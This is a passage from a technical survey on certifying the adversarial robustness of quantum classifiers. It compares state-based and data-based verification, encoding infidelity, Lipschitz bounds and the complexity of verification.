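With basis encoding, a quantum computer can use fewer samples to estimate how often the noisy inputs receive a given label. Franco and colleagues build on QuAdRo, which makes this estimate using Grover's search algorithm. Ordinary sampling needs about 1/δ² runs for a precision of δ, while QuAdRo needs on the order of 1/δ calls to the classifier. At a precision of 0.001, that means a thousand calls instead of a million runs, ignoring constant factors. Franco and colleagues demonstrated the reduction on a time-series task, where it was clearest for large numbers of samples. The method has to make its calls in sequence within a coherent computation, which requires much deeper circuits than independent runs do.

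*QShield* (2026), which studies hybrid models that combine classical and quantum layers, considers smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. Even a label probability of 99.99% would certify a radius below 0.04, while the paper tests attacks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset that can move an input by 0.43. A certificate that covers these attacks at the same label probability would need nearly twelve times as much noise.

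*QUPID* (2026) presents an anomaly detector for electricity grids and derives a certificate from its classical and quantum noise layers together. *Guaranteeing Privacy in Hybrid Quantum Learning through Theoretical Mechanisms* (2026) tests such a combination on three image datasets. Depolarising noise can replace some of the Gaussian noise needed for a given privacy guarantee, which at first improves accuracy under attack. As the depolarising noise increases further, it overwhelms the signal and accuracy falls.

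## Perturbed states or perturbed data: which inputs must be covered

The verifiers of Guan and colleagues and of Assolini and colleagues differ most in the inputs they cover. Guan and colleagues cover every quantum state within a given infidelity of an input state. Assolini and colleagues cover every classical data point in a box around an input, in which each feature may change by up to ε.

### The reasons for each choice

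Guan and colleagues argue that the distance should reflect what people would notice when the adversary is human, and should be physically meaningful when the perturbation comes from the environment. When the data are quantum, only the state can be perturbed. The ground state of a spin chain, for example, doesn't come from a list of features, so there are no feature values to vary within a range. Noise can also produce states that no data point would. If an encoding rotates a qubit about the y axis, its Bloch vector stays in the x–z plane, but a stray rotation about the z axis takes it out of that plane.

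Assolini and colleagues start from images and tables. Altering a photograph or a loan application changes numbers, which become a quantum state only when they are encoded. In *Training robust and generalizable quantum models*, Berberich, Fink and colleagues (2023) call robustness against hardware errors entirely different from robustness against changes in the data.

The handwritten digits fall between the two cases. Guan and colleagues verified robustness on them against arbitrary pure states near each encoded image, and Lin and colleagues recommend considering pure states when the threat is a deliberate attack. But an attacker who can only change pixels cannot produce most of those states.

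### From a shift in the data to infidelity

Suppose each of n features sets the rotation angle of its own qubit, and every angle shifts by δ. The fidelity of one qubit's old and new states is cos²(δ/2). For separate qubits the fidelities multiply, so the infidelity is

1 − cos²ⁿ(δ/2).

For δ = 0.1, the infidelity is about 0.020 with 8 features and 0.22 with 100. Lin and colleagues tested infidelity thresholds from 0.001 to 0.005.

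| Features | Infidelity if every angle shifts by 0.1 | Largest shift within infidelity 0.001 | Largest shift within infidelity 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.063 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.0063 | 0.014 |
| 784 | 0.86 | 0.0023 | 0.0051 |

If black and white correspond to the angles 0 and π, a shift of 0.1 radians is about 8 of the 255 grey levels. An attack of that size on a 28 × 28 image far exceeds the tested thresholds, although each pixel barely changes.

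How infidelity changes with n depends on what the attacker may do. *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) considers a fixed total change spread evenly over the pixels. Each pixel then changes by an amount proportional to 1/n, and the infidelity falls roughly as 1/n instead of growing.

With amplitude encoding, adding a vector w to an image x gives an infidelity of at most (‖w‖/‖x‖)², provided that w is shorter than x. If each pixel changes by up to ε, the bound is (ε/v)², where v is the root-mean-square pixel value, so it doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Dowling, West and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, likewise find that for small ε, the encoded state moves by an amount proportional to √n·ε with angle encoding, but only to ε with amplitude encoding. Their estimate leaves out v, which matters for dark images. With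 v = 0.3, the threshold of 0.0004 that Guan and colleagues used for digits covers changes of up to 0.006 per pixel, or about one and a half grey levels. Amplitude encoding also ignores overall brightness, so doubling every pixel value leaves the state unchanged.

Basis encoding is the other extreme, since changing a single bit gives infidelity 1.

### What a ball of states adds

With angle encoding, the states produced from the box of data lie inside a ball of infidelity 1 − cos²ⁿ(δ/2), so a certificate for the whole ball also covers the box. *Certifiably Robust Encoding Schemes* (Saxena, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) says that state certificates give no guarantee for the classical data, but identifies the missing quantity as the largest distance between encoded states over the permitted data. The formula above gives that distance for angle encoding.

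A data certificate doesn't imply a state certificate, because a state certificate must also cover all the states in the ball that the encoding can't produce. Encoding eight angles gives an 8-dimensional set of states, while the pure states of 8 qubits have 510 dimensions and the mixed ones 65,535. Every encoded state is a product of single-qubit states, whereas almost every pure state in the ball is entangled.

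That can make the state certificate needlessly strict. In the two-qubit circuit from the interval experiments, the label has probability 0.74, so the quick test certifies infidelities up to 0.061. In terms of the input data, this bound allows both angles to shift by 0.35. The true tolerance is 1.29, and interval analysis with merged gates proved a tolerance of at least 0.5.

For the circuit whose qubits never interact, the state certificate allows larger shifts than plain intervals on the amplitudes. The circuit's label is certain, so the certificate extends to infidelity ½. With 8 features, this allows every angle to shift by 0.58, compared with 0.016 for the intervals. But only the first feature affects the label, and the true tolerance is 1.57. With 100 features, the state certificate shrinks to 0.17 because shifts in the 99 irrelevant qubits use up most of the permitted infidelity.

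Liao and colleagues propose mapping states outside the encoded set back into it. Their modified classifier measures each qubit's state separately, finds the pixel values that best match the measurements, and classifies the state that encodes those pixels. They prove a lower bound on its robustness against arbitrary states, given its robustness against encoded ones, but the bound weakens quickly as the number of qubits grows. If no encoded state within trace distance 0.25 changes the label, the bound guarantees that no arbitrary state within 0.002 changes it for 8 qubits, or within 0.00016 for 100 qubits.

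### Lipschitz bounds in data space

Another way to avoid the extra states is to bound how fast the output can change with the data. Berberich and colleagues do this for circuits made of gates

exp(−i(wⱼ·x + θⱼ)Hⱼ),

where x is the data vector, the matrix Hⱼ fixes the kind of gate, and training chooses the weights wⱼ and the offset θⱼ. The output f(x) is the expected value of a measured quantity M. They prove that

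|f(x + v) − f(x)| ≤ L‖v‖, with L = 2‖M‖ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖‖Hⱼ‖.

In the proof, changing x by v changes gate j by at most |wⱼ·v|‖Hⱼ‖, so the whole circuit changes by at most the sum of these bounds over the gates. The factor of 2 appears because the circuit acts on both sides of M.

With two labels, f can be 2p − 1, where p is the probability of one label, so the label changes only when f changes sign. If f(x) = 0.5, no perturbation shorter than 0.5/L can change the label. Computing this bound requires only the weights and the output at x, and takes no more work for 100 qubits than for one.

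The drawback is that this gives loose bounds. The next table shows several bounds for 8 features, each rotating its own qubit once, with a label probability of 0.75.

| Bound | Certified shift of every angle |
|---|---|
| L with the Euclidean norm | 0.022 |
| L with the largest single change as the norm | 0.063 |
| Trace distance between the encoded states | 0.18 |
| Infidelity between the encoded states | 0.19 |

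Berberich and colleagues use the Euclidean norm but note that other norms also work. For a box of data, measuring the perturbation by its largest change in any one feature gives a bound nearly three times tighter. Comparing the encoded states gives a tighter bound still, because small rotations of separate qubits combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is less than their sum. This comparison requires the circuit to encode all the data before applying any trained gates. Many circuits instead alternate between data and trained gates, a design called data re-uploading, and the formula for L also covers those.

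The formula also suggests how to train a more robust model. Berberich and colleagues add a penalty λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖²‖Hⱼ‖² to the training objective. They tested this on a 3-qubit circuit that classified points in a square of side 2 as inside or outside a circle. With λ = 0.5, L fell to 3.67, so a point with output 0.5 is safe within a distance of 0.136. Without noise, that model was less accurate than the unpenalised one, but under strong noise it was more accurate. A model with λ = 0.2 beat the unpenalised one at almost every noise level. These accuracies come from 200 random perturbations per test point, so unlike L they give no worst-case guarantee.

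In a follow-up paper, *The interplay of robustness and generalization in quantum machine learning*, Berberich, Fellner and Holm (2025) apply the penalty to a 4-qubit model that reads 12 values of a chaotic time series and estimates its underlying parameter. Each value sets two rotations on every qubit, 96 in total. A useful guarantee requires small weights, because if all the weights were 1, L would be 96 and a perturbation of length 0.021 would be enough to make the bound exceed the whole output range.

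Many models fix the weights in advance and train only the offsets, so the bound L stays the same throughout training. Suppose a qubit rotates about the y axis by x, then about the x axis by a trained angle θ. The output along z is cos θ cos x, so training θ can make the output arbitrarily insensitive to x, while L remains 1. Berberich and colleagues conclude that such training cannot systematically influence robustness, which is true of the bound but not necessarily of the model. K*, the largest rate of change over all states, is 1 for noise-free models for a similar reason, since both bounds ignore which states the data produce.

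For a single rotation, a fixed bound can be almost exact. *Inherent interpretability provides inherent value in quantum machine learning* (2026) presents an encoding in which the distance between two states is between 1/π and ½ times the distance between their data points. The factor ½ makes the certified radius equal to the gap between the output and the decision threshold, whatever the trained parameters. With output cos x and threshold 0, an input at x = π/3 gets a radius of 0.5, while its true distance to the boundary is 0.524. The factor 1/π keeps the states of different inputs apart.

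Lipschitz constants multiply when one step follows another, so the method also covers hybrid models. *Guaranteeing Privacy in Hybrid Quantum Learning through Theoretical Mechanisms* combines the constant of a classical layer with the constant of the encoding that follows it.

Saxena and colleagues use noise to limit the distance between encoded states. Their method adds a random shift to the data before encoding and averages the resulting states. For a rotation about the z axis, Gaussian shifts with standard deviation s multiply the off-diagonal entries of the qubit's density matrix by exp(−s²/2). A dephasing channel has the same effect, so the hardware can produce the averaged state without sampling shifts.

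Two averaged states can't be easier to tell apart than the noisy data they come from. With s = 0.5, data points 0.1 apart therefore give states with trace distance at most 0.08, whatever the encoding. Without noise, the trace distance would be 0.47 if the feature rotated 100 qubits. The smoothing also makes real differences between classes harder to detect, and Saxena and colleagues report that the amount of noise drastically affects both ordinary and certified accuracy.

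### Does vulnerability grow with dimension?

A state certificate would be of little use if nearly every state lay close to a decision boundary. In *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, Liu and Wittek (2019) argue that this happens in high dimensions because of concentration of measure, the fact that most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the boundary of any region that covers half of it.

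They draw a d × d unitary matrix uniformly at random (from the Haar measure), where d = 2ⁿ for n qubits, and apply it to a fixed state. Suppose the classifier mislabels a share μ of the states prepared this way. If the probability of finding a mislabelled case within distance ε is to stay below R, then

ε² < (4/d) ln(2/(μ(1 − R))).

Here ε is the Euclidean distance between the matrices, calculated from their entries. Liu and Wittek convert this distance into an infidelity of order 1/d² and conclude that ruling out such a perturbation takes at least on the order of d⁴ copies of the state, which could cancel a quantum speed-up.

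The translation overstates the effect because it uses the overlap of the two unitaries averaged over all input states, but an attacker needs to change only one state. For a random state, a noise-free classifier that reads one qubit outputs label probabilities that differ from ½ by roughly 1/(2√d), so the typical robustness radius is about 1/(4d), or 0.001 for 8 qubits and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for 20. By Liu and Wittek's formula, detecting such a perturbation takes on the order of d² copies instead of d⁴, which is still exponential in the number of qubits.

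*Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (2021) extends the argument to a single adversarial example that fools k classifiers. Fooling all k requires only a slightly larger perturbation than fooling one.

Liao and colleagues reply that real inputs are not random states. The product states that encode images have measure zero among all states. If a classifier puts everything that isn't an image of a digit into a separate class, that class has measure 1, and the theorem implies nothing about the digits. They model real data as the output of a smooth generator fed with Gaussian noise. Under this model, the upper limit on the tolerable trace distance falls no faster than about 1/√n. This removes a reason for pessimism, but an upper limit doesn't prove that any classifier is robust.

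The experiments on encoded images support their reply. A noise-free classifier that reads one qubit would have a radius above 0.001 for about 31% of random 8-qubit states, and above 0.003 for about 8%. Lin and colleagues' quick test certified 90.6% of clothing images at 0.001 and 93.8% of handwritten digits at 0.003.

Dowling and colleagues add that training pushes inputs away from the boundary. The bound with K* = 1 keeps a label safe up to a trace distance of half the margin |f|, where f is the output. They argue that if the average margin on enough training data exceeds ½, new inputs from the same distribution will, with high probability, tolerate a trace distance of ⅛, regardless of the number of qubits. An average above ½ doesn't guarantee this, because nearly two-thirds of the inputs could have margins just below the required ¼ if the classifier were certain about the rest. Still, trained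 margins need not shrink as qubits are added, so the tolerated trace distance need not shrink either. But with angle encoding, the guarantee covers only data changes smaller than about 1/√n per feature.

### Polynomial or NP-hard?

Guan and colleagues call verification over states efficient, while Assolini and colleagues prove that verification over data is NP-hard. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of problem size. The semidefinite program for states takes polynomial time in the matrix dimension, which is 2ⁿ for n qubits. In the hardness proof, size is the number of qubits and gates. A circuit with 50 gates on 30 qubits is small by that measure, but its matrices have about a billion rows.

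The proof turns a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of clauses with three conditions each, into a circuit. Each variable becomes a feature that rotates its own qubit about the y axis, with angle 0 for false and π for true. Controlled-NOT gates with several controls then evaluate each clause and combine the results in one output qubit, which is 1 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. The number of gates grows linearly with the number of variables and clauses.

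Assolini and colleagues consider only the angles 0 and π, but the construction also works when the angles can take any value in between. The encoded state is then a superposition of assignments, and the output probability is a weighted average of their results. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 0 throughout the box. If some assignment does, one corner of the box gives 1, while any assignment that violates a clause gives 0. The classifier is therefore robust on the box exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Their example is

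(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

Six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the centre of the box, where every angle is π/2, gives label 1 with probability 0.75. The corner where all variables are false gives label 0, so the classifier is not robust.

The box in this construction is large (ε = π/2), but repeating each rotation 16 times produces the same range of angles from an input change of only 0.1. As in a ReLU network, the difficulty comes from the number of combinations, which here are the corners of the data box.

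Verification over states is also hard when measured by circuit size. The same construction works for any Boolean formula, and the label of the unperturbed input then depends on whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. Deciding that is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, so computing even this one label is NP-hard. The reduction does not show hardness for a verifier allowed time polynomial in 2ⁿ, because such a verifier could try every assignment. The reduction also leaves open how hard verification becomes when a few qubits encode many features.

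### Is a continuum of data computable?

Assolini and colleagues' interval analysis proved the two-qubit circuit robust for every real input in its box. Yet they also state that verification is not computable when the inputs are real numbers, reasoning that a program would have to run the circuit on infinitely many inputs. They therefore restrict the inputs to finitely many numbers of fixed precision. Their argument against real inputs is close to Lin and colleagues' argument about quantum states, and it fails for the same reason.

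A general procedure exists when the numbers involved are algebraic, meaning that they are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. Take one centre, and replace each cos(xⱼ/2) and sin(xⱼ/2) by variables cⱼ and sⱼ with

cⱼ² + sⱼ² = 1.

Gates multiply and add these variables, so every outcome probability is a polynomial in them. If the gate entries and the sines and cosines of the interval endpoints are algebraic, the limits of the box become polynomial inequalities as well. The verifier must then determine whether any real values satisfy these conditions and make another label at least as probable. Tarski proved that an algorithm can always decide such problems. The algorithm may take a very long time, but it doesn't need to round the inputs.

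The hand calculation that settled the two-qubit circuit was a small case of this, since it reduced to finding the sign of a polynomial in cos x₀ and cos x₁.

Trained angles are usually decimals such as 0.99, whose sines and cosines are not algebraic, so Tarski's result doesn't apply directly. Interval analysis can still settle almost every case by splitting the box into smaller pieces and increasing the precision. If the correct label leads by a positive margin throughout the box, the analysis will prove it once the pieces are small enough and the precision is high enough. If another label leads somewhere, a search through rational inputs will eventually find such a point. The procedure might run forever only if another label ties with the correct one at some input but none leads it anywhere in the box.

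A separate problem is that the definition behind the claim, as printed, requires robustness around every possible centre at once. Since the output probabilities change continuously with the data, only a classifier that gives every input the same label could satisfy it. The algorithm in the same paper checks one centre at a time, which is the check a user would want.
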